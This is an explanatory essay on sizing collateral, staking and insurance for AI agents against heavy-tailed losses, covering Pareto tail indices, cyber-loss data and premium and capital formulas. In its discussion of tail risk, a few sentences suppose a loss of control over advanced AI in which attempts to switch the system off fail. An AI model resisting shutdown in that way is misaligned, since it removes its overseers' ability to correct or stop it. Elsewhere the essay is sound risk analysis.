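# Sizing collateral against heavy-tailed and catastrophic harms

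## What collateral is and how its size is usually set

Collateral is money or property that a person or firm commits in advance and forfeits if a defined harm or breach occurs. Building contractors, securities traders and borrowers routinely post it, under names such as bond, margin, deposit or stake. Software designers have recently adapted it to AI agents, which are programs that run on a large language model and take actions such as placing orders or moving funds with little or no human oversight. Either the developer, who trains the model, or the deployer, who puts the agent to work, can post the collateral.

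Collateral can provide money to pay the victim, and it gives its owner a reason to avoid the harm. For most commercial risks, calculating how much is enough takes only routine arithmetic. The calculation is harder when most harms cost a few dollars, a few might cost billions, and the worst, such as civilization-scale damage from AI agents, are ones that no amount of money could repair.

### Bonds, escrow, staking and insurance

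Four arrangements are common, and they differ mainly in whose money is at risk. Some use a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money by fixed rules and runs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger).

| Arrangement | Who puts up the money | Who holds it | Trigger | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance bond | A surety (guarantor), for a fee from the contractor | The surety, until a claim | The contractor fails to perform | The client |
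| Escrow | The buyer | A third party or smart contract | The seller fails to deliver | The buyer, as a refund |
| Staking | The service provider | A smart contract or custody vault | Someone proves a breach | Varies: a common treasury, an insurance pool, whoever reported the breach |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, out of premiums and its own capital | The insurer | The policyholder is legally liable for a harm | The injured third party |

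Performance bonds are common in construction. The surety pays the client if the contractor does not finish the job, and can normally recover the money from the contractor afterwards, so the contractor still has something to lose. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the equivalents in other trades: doctors and lawyers carry liability insurance, online marketplaces hold payments in escrow, and financial markets require margin from traders.

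Escrow protects only the purchase price. Agents need it because x402, a payment standard for agents, moves the money in a single step, and *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that this leaves no room to hold funds while the buyer waits for delivery. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines the Agent Commerce Protocol, a working marketplace where the client's payment goes into a shared smart contract. The contract later pays the provider, or refunds the client if the job fails or expires.

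This stops being enough once an agent has to handle the client's own money before anyone can check the result. Hua and colleagues give the example of a client who pays a $2 fee to have $10 changed into Canadian dollars. The fee can be held in escrow, but the agent needs the $10 to make the exchange. The service provider therefore posts $1 of collateral, which covers a tenth of the $10 at risk. The client also pays a $0.20 premium to an underwriter, who prices and takes on the risk and promises to reimburse covered losses up to a limit. If the limit is the full $10 and the underwriter collects the forfeited collateral, the underwriter breaks even when about one exchange in 45 loses the full $10.

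In staking, the provider locks up its own money, and a proven breach leads to "slashing", the confiscation of some or all of it. The victim often doesn't have first claim on this money, so slashing can punish a breach without compensating anyone for it. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) presents a staking system for catching contradictory records in supply chains, and suggests dividing a slashed stake among the party that exposed the contradiction, others who corroborated it, and the system's treasury.

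Liability insurance works in roughly the opposite way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance hosted by the research organisation GovAI, defines it as cover for the policyholder's legal liability to third parties. The insurer pays up to a policy limit. Below that limit, the policyholder loses only the premium and the deductible, the part of each claim it pays itself. Victims are compensated, but a well-insured deployer has less reason to be careful unless the insurer ties the premium to the deployer's precautions.

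### Two sizing rules

Write S for the stake, H for the harm, G for what the responsible party gains from a deliberate breach, and q for the chance that the breach ends in forfeiture. A stake meant to compensate must be at least as large as the harm:

S ≥ H

A stake meant to deter must make the breach a losing bet. The cheat's expected profit is G − qS, so the condition is

qS ≥ G, or equivalently S ≥ G/q.

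Cochinescu derives this second rule for a cheat who keeps the gain even after detection. If detection also cancels the gain, the expected profit falls to (1 − q)G − qS, and a smaller stake of (1 − q)G/q is enough. At q = 0.5, the required stake is 2G if the cheat keeps the gain and G if detection cancels it. Cochinescu recommends the larger stake because, in a physical supply chain, the fake part is often installed and the payment cleared before anyone notices. Both versions assume a one-time encounter and a cheat who cares only about average profit.

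The compensation rule and the deterrence rule generally give different amounts. Suppose a deployer can collect a $1,000 kickback by having its purchasing agent buy from a bad supplier, and the client loses $5,000 as a result. The compensation rule sets collateral at $5,000. The deterrence rule gives $2,000 if half of such breaches end in forfeiture, but $10,000, twice the harm, if only one in ten does. If the loss is a pure accident, the deployer gains nothing from it, so the deterrence rule gives zero even though the client still loses $5,000. Achieving both effects requires using the larger amount and making sure the money reaches the client.

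The size of the collateral depends heavily on q, the chance of forfeiture, which can be well below the chance that somebody notices a problem. Cochinescu's system, for example, slashes collateral only when the evidence identifies the culprit, and it cannot catch a party whose lies are consistent with one another.

The size of the stake also depends on the income a provider would earn honestly, because cheating forfeits it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a service provider that handles other people's money for a fee, can steal some fraction of it, and posts a stake proportional to the amount handled. If cheating always forfeits the stake and only a single period's payoffs are compared, the stake must cover roughly the fraction the provider could steal minus its fee. A provider that could steal half the money and earns a 2 percent fee would need a stake of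 about 48 percent of the amount handled, before counting the costs of doing the work, locking up capital and starting again under a new name. A valuable reputation lowers the required stake, but by less when the provider can cheaply replace its identity.

### The ordinary case

Most losses from a purchasing agent come from routine errors, such as ordering the wrong item, duplicating an order, or issuing an improper refund. Suppose the agent places 10,000 orders a year, 1 percent of them go wrong independently of one another, and each failure costs the client $50. The client can then expect 100 failures and a loss of $5,000 a year.

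The actual number of failures will vary around 100. If failures are independent, the standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10 failures, which is $500. A stake equal to the average plus three standard deviations is $6,500, and losses will exceed it in fewer than one year in 500. Insurance regulators typically use a 1-in-200-year loss, which here is about $6,300. An insurer would hold the average as reserves, to cover the losses it expects, and the rest as risk capital, to cover losses above that.

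The average total loss grows in proportion to the number of orders, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the safety margin shrinks relative to the average loss.

| Orders a year | Average loss | Standard deviation | Stake (average + 3 s.d.) | Stake per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | $50 | $200 | $2.00 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $6,500 | $0.65 |
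| 1,000,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 | $515,000 | $0.52 |

With a million orders, the stake is barely more than the average loss. This is why insuring everyday risks is cheap, and why a deployer with a year or two of records could set a sensible stake without much theory.

### How AgentCity sets a stake

For deliberate breaches, a detailed recent calculation comes from Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, a design for a blockchain economy in which agents with different owners take on tasks and every agent traces back to a responsible human. For a high-risk task worth $100,000, they calculate a minimum stake of $376,259. The figure is an application of the deterrence rule, with one extra term because AgentCity confiscates only a third of the stake:

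S = $100,000 / (0.805 × 0.33) ≈ $376,000

The $100,000 is the gain from cheating, on the worst-case assumption that a cheat can take the whole value of the task. The 0.805 is the chance of detection. Three agents perform the same task, and the system accepts a result on which two agree. Ruan and Zhang assume that each honest agent has a 50 percent chance of spotting a subtle manipulation, and that each agent has a 12 percent chance of being willing to collude. With no colluders (68 percent of cases), the chance that at least one agent notices is 87.5 percent. With one colluder (28 percent of cases), it is 75 percent. Two or more colluders control the vote, so the chance of detection is zero. Weighting these cases by their probabilities gives 0.805.

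These inputs are assumed rather than measured. The 12 percent comes from an assumed formula for how registration deposits discourage bad actors, and the even chance is the midpoint of an assumed range from 0.33 to 0.67. Changing them changes the required stake considerably. If the chance is 0.33, the stake rises to about $481,000, and if the three checkers always make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might, it rises to $631,000. Ruan and Zhang recommend tripling the minimum as a safety margin, which brings it to about $1.13 million. Before tripling, the minimum falls to about $94,000 for tasks where a cheat could capture only 25 percent of the value, and to about $28,000 where a cheat could capture only 7.5 percent.

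Most of the multiple comes from partial confiscation. If AgentCity took the whole stake, the same inputs would give about $124,000. Full confiscation seems to deter strongly. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies staking by operators who run AI models for others, and in its simulations full confiscation left every strategic cheat with a net loss of 84 to 87 percent. Deployed systems nonetheless confiscate only part of the stake.

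An honest provider gets the stake back, so it loses only the return the money would have earned elsewhere. Ruan and Zhang put this cost at about $52 for a one-day task at 5 percent a year, and $103 at 10 percent. An institution with idle capital could afford that, but it would shut out small operators, as Ruan and Zhang acknowledge. Their prototype uses far smaller stakes, between $0.38 and $5 per task. They calculate that the smallest stake deters only providers who would gain less than about ten cents by cheating.

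The formula has two limits that matter for larger harms. If none of the checks can detect an attack, q is zero and no finite stake deters it, as Ruan and Zhang acknowledge. The formula also leaves out H, so if a $100,000 task caused $10 million of damage to outsiders, the required stake would still be $376,000. AgentCity would confiscate about $124,000 of that stake and split the confiscated amount equally between its treasury and an insurance pool.

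### A scale for harms

Trout and colleagues follow the insurance industry in using "catastrophic" for rare events that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They use "societal-scale" for events above roughly $50 billion, which private insurers can hardly cover. Many writers on AI policy use "catastrophic" for societal-scale events, so the size of loss the word refers to can differ by a factor of a hundred between two documents.

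| Level | Rough size of loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Below hundreds of millions of dollars | Improper refunds, deleted code, leaked customer data |
| Catastrophic | From hundreds of millions of dollars | The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, after a faulty security update: tens of billions in the US |
| Societal-scale | From about $50 billion | The attacks of 11 September 2001: about $150 billion in the US. COVID-19: about $20 trillion in the US |
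| Extinction | No usable figure | Loss of control over advanced AI, in the worst case some experts describe |

Extinction needs its own level because nobody would remain to collect the money, and Trout and colleagues state that no institution can insure it. The compensation rule is awkward even for societal-scale losses, one level down. Full collateral against a $50 billion harm means locking up $50 billion, which at 5 percent costs $2.5 billion a year, for an event that may never happen.

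### Where the ordinary case breaks down

The purchasing agent's stake was easy to set because every failure cost $50. Setting a stake is harder when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are common enough to dominate the total. A deployer's records may then show years of small claims and still be a poor guide to the average loss, because a single future loss could multiply it. The tail index measures how quickly large losses become rare. In the heaviest-tailed models, where this index is low, no stable average exists.

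The calculation also relied on failures being independent. Suppose instead that they all come from one cause, such as a faulty model update that has a 1 percent chance each year of spoiling all 10,000 orders, at a loss of $50 each. The average loss is still $5,000 a year, but the client loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500,000 in the other. A stake of $6,500 would cover only 1.3 percent of that loss. Adding more orders no longer helps, because the same update spoils those too.

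Finally, $50 fully compensated the client because a refund undoes a wrong purchase. No payment can undo some harms, such as a death, and for these the rule S ≥ H has no clear value of H.

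## Heavy-tailed losses and averages that never settle

Insured losses from cyberattacks vary widely, unlike the purchasing agent's uniform $50 failures. Carrier Management (2025) reported on 10,402 cyber claims from 2020 to 2024, ranging from under $1,000 to over $500 million. At one insurer, claims above $1 million made up 88 percent of all cyber losses over a decade, according to AXA XL's *Large loss claims account for 88% of all its global cyber losses* (2025). Setting collateral against such losses requires knowing how often the very large ones occur.

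### Power laws and the Pareto distribution

Under a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds some size x falls in proportion to a fixed power of x. The Pareto distribution follows this rule exactly, starting from a minimum loss θ:

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x ≥ θ

The exponent α is the tail index. A loss ten times as large is 10^α times rarer, which means 100 times rarer with α = 2 but only five times with α = 0.7. If the minimum loss is $1 million and α is 0.7, half of all losses fall below $2.7 million, yet one in 126 exceeds $1 billion and one in about 16,000 exceeds $1 trillion.

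Real losses seldom follow a power law at every size. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) therefore uses a looser definition, P(X > x) = L(x)/x^α, where L(cx)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed c > 0. The tail index α then describes only the large losses, so two deployers with the same everyday claims could have quite different tail indices.

### Why the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less

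The average loss is the sum of every possible loss multiplied by its probability. We can sort the possible losses into bands, from $1 million to $10 million, from $10 million to $100 million, and so on. Losses in each band are ten times larger and 10^α times rarer than those in the band below, so each band adds 10^(1−α) times as much to the average as the one below it.

If α is 1.5, each band adds about a third as much as the one below it, and the total comes to $3 million. If α is 1, every band adds the same amount, and since there is no last band, the total has no limit. If α is 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below it. In general, the Pareto mean is αθ/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite when α is 1 or less, as Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) note in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*. The standard deviation, which set the purchasing agent's safety margin, is already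 infinite when α is 2 or less.

Distributions like this are easy to produce. Chen and Wang give the example of picking a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and dividing 1 by it. Half the results are below 2, but occasionally the number picked is very close to zero and the result is enormous. The tail index is 1, so the mean is infinite.

Any actual record of losses has a finite average, but this average doesn't settle down as the record grows. The largest of n Pareto losses is typically around θ × n^(1/α), where θ is the minimum loss. For θ = $1 million and α = 0.7, this gives the following values.

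| Losses on record | Typical largest loss | Amount that one loss adds to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $720 million | $7 million |
| 1,000 | $19 billion | $19 million |
| 10,000 | $518 billion | $52 million |

The running average drifts downward while ordinary losses come in and jumps when a new record loss arrives. Over time the jumps outweigh the declines, so the average rises. A deployer who set its stake at the average of its first 100 losses would probably find the stake too small after 1,000 losses, even if its agents had not changed.

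When the tail index α is slightly above 1, the average settles, but slowly. With α = 1.24, halving the error in the average takes about 36 times as much data, compared with four times for refunds of similar size.

### Estimating the tail index

The Hill estimator, a standard method, uses only the largest losses on record:

1. Sort the losses by size and choose a high threshold u.
2. Divide each of the k losses above u by u, and take the natural logarithm of each ratio.
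3. Average the k logarithms.
4. Divide 1 by that average. The result is the estimate of α.

Suppose the threshold is $10 million and five losses exceed it, of $12 million, $15 million, $25 million, $60 million and $400 million. Dividing each loss by the threshold and taking natural logarithms gives 0.18, 0.41, 0.92, 1.79 and 3.69. These average 1.40, and the estimate of the tail index is the reciprocal, 0.72. The fitted model then has no finite average, because that requires a tail index above 1. Without the $400 million loss, the estimate would be 1.21 and the average would be finite.

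More data narrows the range, because the standard error of the estimate is about α/√k when k, the number of losses above the threshold, is reasonably large. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, it takes about 21 such losses to tell a tail index of 0.7 from 1, and about 310 to tell 0.9 from 1. Chen and Wang cite a rule of thumb that the threshold should leave only the top 1 to 5 percent of losses, so getting 310 losses above it requires a record of more than 6,000. Few new lines of insurance have that many. The calculation assumes that losses are independent and follow a power law above the threshold.

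The other common method fits a generalized Pareto distribution. The analyst again picks a high threshold, but this time subtracts it from each larger loss, and then looks for the two parameters that make these excesses most probable under the formula

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape, and when ξ is positive, α equals 1/ξ. A fitted ξ of 1 or more means an infinite mean. The method is supported by a theorem that, for a very wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to this form. Analysts often check the fit by plotting the average excess against the threshold to see whether it forms a straight line. Chen and Wang warn that this check fails when the mean is infinite, which is when it would be most useful.

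Both methods depend on the threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that don't follow the power law, while a high one leaves very few data points. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, tried several automatic rules for choosing the threshold. For malicious cyber incidents, measured by the number of accounts affected, four rules gave tail indices of 0.64, 0.82, 0.84 and 1.29 from the same database.

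### Estimates for real losses

Chen and Wang's survey gathers tail indices from many fields. Its nuclear figure comes from Hofert and Wüthrich (2012), its cyber figure from Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020), its figure for banks from Moscadelli (2004), and its earthquake figure from Ibragimov and colleagues (2009).

| Kind of loss | Estimated α | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 | Infinite |
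| Cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 | Infinite |
| Some windstorm catastrophes | About 0.7 | Infinite |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada | About 0.85 | Infinite |
| Banks' operational losses (fraud, errors, failed systems) | 0.7–1.2 | Infinite for most business lines |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 | Depends on where in the range α lies |

These figures are uncertain. Moscadelli's estimates of α were below 1 for six of eight lines of banking business, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two of those six. The earthquake range comes from seismic theory rather than a direct fit to insurance claims. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model, even when such a model fits better.

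### The dispute over cyber losses

Cyber losses matter most here because they are the usual stand-in for losses from AI agents. For some years the evidence seemed to show that the mean cyber loss was infinite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) applied the Hill estimator to losses from 2008 to 2020 and concluded that this was largely true regardless of business sector.

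By contrast, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, estimated a tail index of 1.24, with a 95 percent range of 1.21 to 1.26. This implies that the mean loss is finite, a condition they regard as necessary for insurance. They studied 60,985 complaints with a reported financial loss, filed with the Gendarmerie, the French police force that covers rural areas and the outskirts of towns. Their method fits one curve to the whole range of losses and finds the threshold automatically, at about €10,000.

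The narrow range comes from repeating one method on ten subsamples, each leaving out a tenth of the data, so it doesn't reflect the choice of method. When Dacorogna and colleagues ran the Hill estimator on the same complaints, the tail index was about 1.04, with an interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.8. A standard maximum-likelihood fit gave 1.02, and its range also includes 1. They prefer their own figure because its curve follows the very largest losses more closely. That is a fair argument, but it depends on the few points at the far end of the tail. Individuals and small firms also have less to lose than a multinational, so complaints from them could well have a lighter tail than cyber losses as a whole.

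A year later, Eling and colleagues still found a tail index below 1 in most of their samples, but their estimates for money losses are close enough to 1 that many of the intervals include 1.

| Sample (money losses, from 2001) | Losses above threshold | Estimated α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious incidents, Advisen database | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Negligent incidents, Advisen database | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
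| Malicious incidents, SAS database | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| Negligent incidents, SAS database | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |

Only the second row excludes a finite mean, and it has 34 data points. The tails were much heavier for counts of stolen or exposed records than for dollar amounts, with estimates of 0.43 and 0.50 in a third database.

Doubtful data adds to the problem. In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022) analyzed 3,792 losses from Advisen and noted that some of the largest reported amounts may never have become actual losses. Their estimate of the tail index changed a great deal when they trimmed the largest values. The insurance premiums they calculated ranged from affordable to prohibitive depending on the method.

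The most recent evidence concerns events that hit many organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. The number of victims fitted a power law with a tail index of about 0.74, so events with at least ten times as many victims were about 5.5 times rarer. A lognormal distribution and a power law that falls away faster at very large sizes fitted at least as well, and both have finite means.

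Converting victims to dollars can also change the tail index. If ten times as many victims means ten times the loss, dollar losses have the same tail index as victim numbers, 0.74. If it consistently means less than 5.5 times the loss, the mean dollar loss is finite. Henderson and colleagues treat victim numbers as a rough proxy for loss and estimate that an event of about $200 billion, 100 times the largest in their data, should occur every 206 years on average. The standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

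On present evidence, the tail index for monetary cyber losses is near 1, but the data don't show whether it is above or below 1. A deployer shouldn't choose the finite-mean estimate just because it makes the arithmetic possible.

### The world's wealth is finite

Chen and Wang defend the use of infinite-mean models, though they accept that every real loss has a ceiling because nobody can lose more money than exists. A loss with a ceiling has a finite mean, but they argue that infinite-mean models often fit the available data better and that imposing a ceiling can give varying or misleading answers.

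A worked example shows how much the answer varies. Take the Pareto loss with a minimum of $1 million and α = 0.7, and count any loss above a ceiling c as equal to c. With c in millions of dollars, the average loss in millions is

1 + (c^0.3 − 1)/0.3

At a ceiling of $1 billion, c is 1,000 and c^0.3 is 7.94, which gives about $24 million. The table repeats the calculation for higher ceilings and other tail indices.

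| α | Ceiling of $1 billion | Ceiling of $1 trillion | Ceiling of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $24 million | $208 million | $835 million |
| 1.0 | $7.9 million | $14.8 million | $19.4 million |
| 1.24 | $4.4 million | $5.0 million | $5.1 million |
| 1.5 | $2.9 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |

The ceiling hardly affects the average at α = 1.5, and changes it by less than a fifth at 1.24. At 0.7, the average rises 35-fold between the lowest ceiling and the highest. The objection is correct but of little practical help, because the average then depends so heavily on the assumed ceiling. A stake equal to the average loss could be $24 million or $835 million, and past losses would not be enough to determine which. A record of 100 such losses has a 45 percent chance of containing none above $1 billion, so it provides almost no evidence about whether losses stop at $1 trillion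 or at $100 trillion. Martin Weitzman's theorem on climate catastrophes leads to a similar dependence on an assumed limit.

An insurer can avoid the problem by setting a policy limit, which caps what it pays. Somebody else bears any loss above that limit.

Some quantities, such as value at risk (the loss exceeded only with a stated small probability), stay finite even without a ceiling on losses. But expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, is infinite whenever the mean loss is. Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved that pooling independent infinite-mean Pareto losses across a group can make each member worse off.

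### What is known about losses from AI agents

Nobody has a long enough record of AI agents' losses to estimate a tail index, so researchers use data from related fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for pricing insurance on agents, takes its cost figures from cyber, software and AI incident records, but does not treat them as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims.

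Using public data on AI systems generally, Trout and colleagues found that reported incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. They caution that the data is too noisy and covers too short a time for strong conclusions. They also found that the largest losses appear to be growing. In 2022 the notable case was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements in its AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful-death suits against AI companies have followed.

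The falling incident rate helps with the part of a stake that covers everyday losses, but it provides little information about the tail, which depends on how large losses are when they happen. The growth of the largest losses is weaker evidence of a heavy tail than it seems. The largest loss so far tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the tail is light, and a sum claimed in a lawsuit may be far more than anyone ends up paying. Trout and colleagues say only that losses could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control the extreme risks.

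The case for a heavy tail therefore rests mainly on scenarios and on an analogy with cyberattacks. Agents run on the same networks and software as the victims of those attacks, so their failures could spread in similar ways. For scenarios, Trout and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system, and to the possibility that a later model could help someone make a biological weapon. Such scenarios show how a very large loss could happen, but not that the probability of a loss falls with its size as slowly as a power law with α below 1 requires, since a light-tailed distribution can also include a rare disaster.

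The best reason to doubt that the mean is infinite is that people react to a disaster as it unfolds. A power law fitted to small events assumes that the process that turns a $10 million loss into a $100 million one continues unchanged up to $100 billion. Henderson and colleagues argue that this may not hold for cyberattacks. When the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, companies that had not yet been infected switched off their computers when they heard the news. Research on data breaches also suggests that the cost per stolen record falls as breaches get larger. If deployers cut off a misbehaving agent in the same way, large losses would be rarer than the small ones suggest, and the mean could well be finite.

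This argument is persuasive for failures that people can see and have time to stop. It is weaker for agents that can move money or alter systems within seconds, and it gives no reassurance about a loss of control over advanced AI, where attempts to switch the system off have already failed. More years of claims data may not settle the matter either. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete unaided is doubling roughly every four months. A record long enough to estimate a tail index would therefore mostly describe systems far less capable than those in use.

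## Formulas for premiums and required capital, and which survive an infinite mean

The choice of formula matters if the tail index α of losses from AI agents could lie on either side of 1, because the usual formulas for insurance premiums give no finite answer when α is 1 or less. Expected shortfall, one of the two usual measures for setting capital, is also infinite in that case. The other, value-at-risk, stays finite because it ignores the size of losses beyond a chosen percentile.

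Premiums and capital both matter when sizing a stake, because a deployer that posts its own stake is in effect insuring its own agents. It needs to know what the risk costs on average and how much to set aside for a bad year.

### Premium principles

A premium principle is a rule that turns a loss distribution into a price. The simplest adds a percentage, called a loading, to the average loss E[X]:

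premium = (1 + λ) × E[X]

The loading λ pays for expenses, profit and a safety margin. This principle needs only a finite mean, but the premium doesn't depend on how much losses vary. It is the same for a certain loss of $5,000 as for a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 billion.

The standard deviation principle makes the loading depend on the spread of losses:

premium = E[X] + λ × SD[X]

This premium is finite only if the loss has a finite variance, which for a power law means α above 2. With α at 1.24 or 1.5, the average loss is finite but the premium is infinite.

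The exponential principle starts from an insurer that dislikes large losses more than proportionally. If the insurer values wealth w at −e^(−aw), where a measures its aversion to risk, the price at which it is indifferent between accepting and refusing the risk is

premium = (1/a) × ln E[e^(aX)]

The formula is convenient because the insurer's starting wealth cancels out. But e^(aX) grows faster than any power of X, while the probability of a large loss under a power law shrinks only as a power. The expectation of e^(aX) is therefore infinite for every α, even α = 10.

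Distortion principles change the probabilities instead. The average of a loss that is never negative equals the area under the curve P(X > x), so an insurer can add a margin by raising that curve before measuring the area:

premium = ∫ g(P(X > x)) dx, from 0 to infinity

The function g runs from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1 and increases the probabilities of rare events by the largest factor. The actuary Shaun Wang proposed the two best-known choices of g.

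The proportional hazards version is g(p) = p^(1/ρ), with ρ of 1 or more. At ρ = 1.3, the insurer treats a 1-in-1,000 loss as a 1-in-200 loss. For a Pareto loss, this replaces α with α/ρ, so the premium is finite only if α exceeds ρ and can be infinite even when the mean loss is finite.

Wang's transform is g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + λ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, shifts that number by λ, and converts it back. For normally distributed losses, it gives the same premium as the standard deviation principle. For a Pareto loss, the shift raises the premium without changing the tail index, so the premium is finite whenever the mean is finite.

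These principles can agree closely on ordinary risks. The purchasing agent's errors cost $5,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $500. A 2.5 percent loading on the average gives a premium of $5,125, and the standard deviation principle with λ = 0.25 gives the same premium. The other three principles come within about a dollar of it when a = 0.001 per dollar, ρ = 1.3, and λ = 0.25 for Wang's transform. The table applies the same settings to a single Pareto loss with a minimum of $1 million.

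| Principle | α must be above | Premium at α = 2.5 | Premium at α = 1.5 | Premium at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, no loading | 1 | $1.67 million | $3.00 million | Infinite |
| Expected value | 1 | $1.71 million | $3.08 million | Infinite |
| Standard deviation | 2 | $2.04 million | Infinite | Infinite |
| Exponential | No value is enough | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Proportional hazards | ρ, here 1.3 | $2.08 million | $7.50 million | Infinite |
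| Wang's transform | 1 | $1.91 million | $4.20 million | Infinite |

An insurer could easily miss the failure, because a spreadsheet will always return a premium from a finite record of claims.

A more elaborate loading doesn't make the premium finite, because any distortion that never lowers a probability gives a premium at least as large as the average loss, which is already infinite. At α = 0.7, a distortion can produce a finite price only by understating the probability of rare losses. With g(p) = p², for example, the premium is $3.5 million, but the insurer then treats a 1-in-1,000 loss as one in a million. An insurer charging any fixed premium per risk would eventually pay out more than it collected, because the average loss grows without limit as the number of risks grows.

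The same problem affects decision theory. Chen and Wang show that a risk-averse person's expected utility can be infinitely negative when they face a loss with an infinite mean, which makes every option with that loss look equally bad. They suggest comparing two losses at each probability level and adding up the differences, which can rank the losses but doesn't put a price on either. The usual test of whether one loss is more spread out than another also becomes unreliable. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (Côté and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which doubling a gamble leaves it ranked as no riskier.

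One exception in Chen and Wang's survey is a party with limited liability, whose own losses are capped. A company that can lose only its assets can put a finite value on an infinite-mean risk, because someone else bears the rest of the loss.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) at level p is the smallest amount t that the loss stays within with probability at least p. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average VaR over all levels above p, or roughly the average loss in the worst cases:

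VaR_p = smallest t such that P(X ≤ t) ≥ p

ES_p = (1/(1 − p)) × ∫ VaR_u du, from u = p to u = 1

For a Pareto loss with minimum θ, VaR is the amount x at which (θ/x)^α equals 1 − p:

VaR_p = θ × (1 − p)^(−1/α)

With θ = $1 million and α = 0.7, the 99 percent VaR is $1 million × 100^(1/0.7), or about $720 million. VaR is finite for every α above zero because it depends on a single point of the distribution.

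Pareto losses above any threshold are themselves Pareto distributed, with the same α and the threshold as their new minimum. ES, the average loss beyond VaR, is therefore VaR × α/(α − 1), which is three times VaR when α is 1.5. When α is 1 or less, the losses beyond the threshold also have an infinite mean, so ES is infinite however high the threshold.

Range value at risk is a compromise that averages the worst losses but leaves out the most extreme ones. The result is finite, but it depends mostly on how much is excluded. At α = 0.7, the average over the worst 1 percent of losses, excluding the worst 0.1 percent, is about $3.1 billion. Excluding only the worst 0.01 percent raises it to $10.5 billion.

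VaR has a similar weakness, since nothing beyond its threshold affects it. A deployer whose only possible loss is $50 billion, with a chance of 1 in 250 each year, has a 99.5 percent VaR of zero, because no loss occurs in 99.6 percent of years. Its average loss is $200 million a year and its 99.5 percent ES is $40 billion. A stake set by VaR would therefore be zero, even though this kind of deployer ought to worry a regulator.

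### Subadditivity

A risk measure is subadditive if its value for two risks held together is never more than the sum of its values for each risk separately. A regulator would generally want this property because, without it, a company could reduce its required capital by splitting in two, even though the same losses could still happen.

ES is subadditive, but VaR isn't always. Suppose two independent deployers each have the 1-in-250 chance of a $50 billion loss. Each has a 99.5 percent VaR of zero, so their VaRs sum to zero. But the chance that at least one suffers the loss is about 0.8 percent, above the 0.5 percent cutoff, so their joint VaR is $50 billion.

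For independent Pareto losses, the VaR of the total can be lower or higher than the sum of the separate VaRs, depending on α. If two losses each have a minimum of $1 million and α = 1.5, their separate 99.5 percent VaRs add up to $68 million, while the VaR of their total is about $57 million. With α = 0.7, the separate VaRs add up to $3.9 billion and the VaR of the total is about $5.2 billion. Chen and Wang report that when independent Pareto losses have an infinite mean, the VaR of the total is higher than the sum of the separate VaRs at every probability level.

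### How the required stake depends on α

The table gives VaR for a single Pareto loss with a minimum of $1 million. The last column shows the ratio of ES to VaR.

| α | 99% VaR | 99.5% VaR | 99.9% VaR | ES as a multiple of VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $2.2 billion | $6.8 billion | $100 billion | Infinite |
| 0.7 | $720 million | $1.9 billion | $19.3 billion | Infinite |
| 0.8 | $316 million | $752 million | $5.6 billion | Infinite |
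| 1.0 | $100 million | $200 million | $1 billion | Infinite |
| 1.24 | $41 million | $72 million | $263 million | 5.2 |
| 1.5 | $21.5 million | $34 million | $100 million | 3 |
| 2.0 | $10 million | $14 million | $32 million | 2 |

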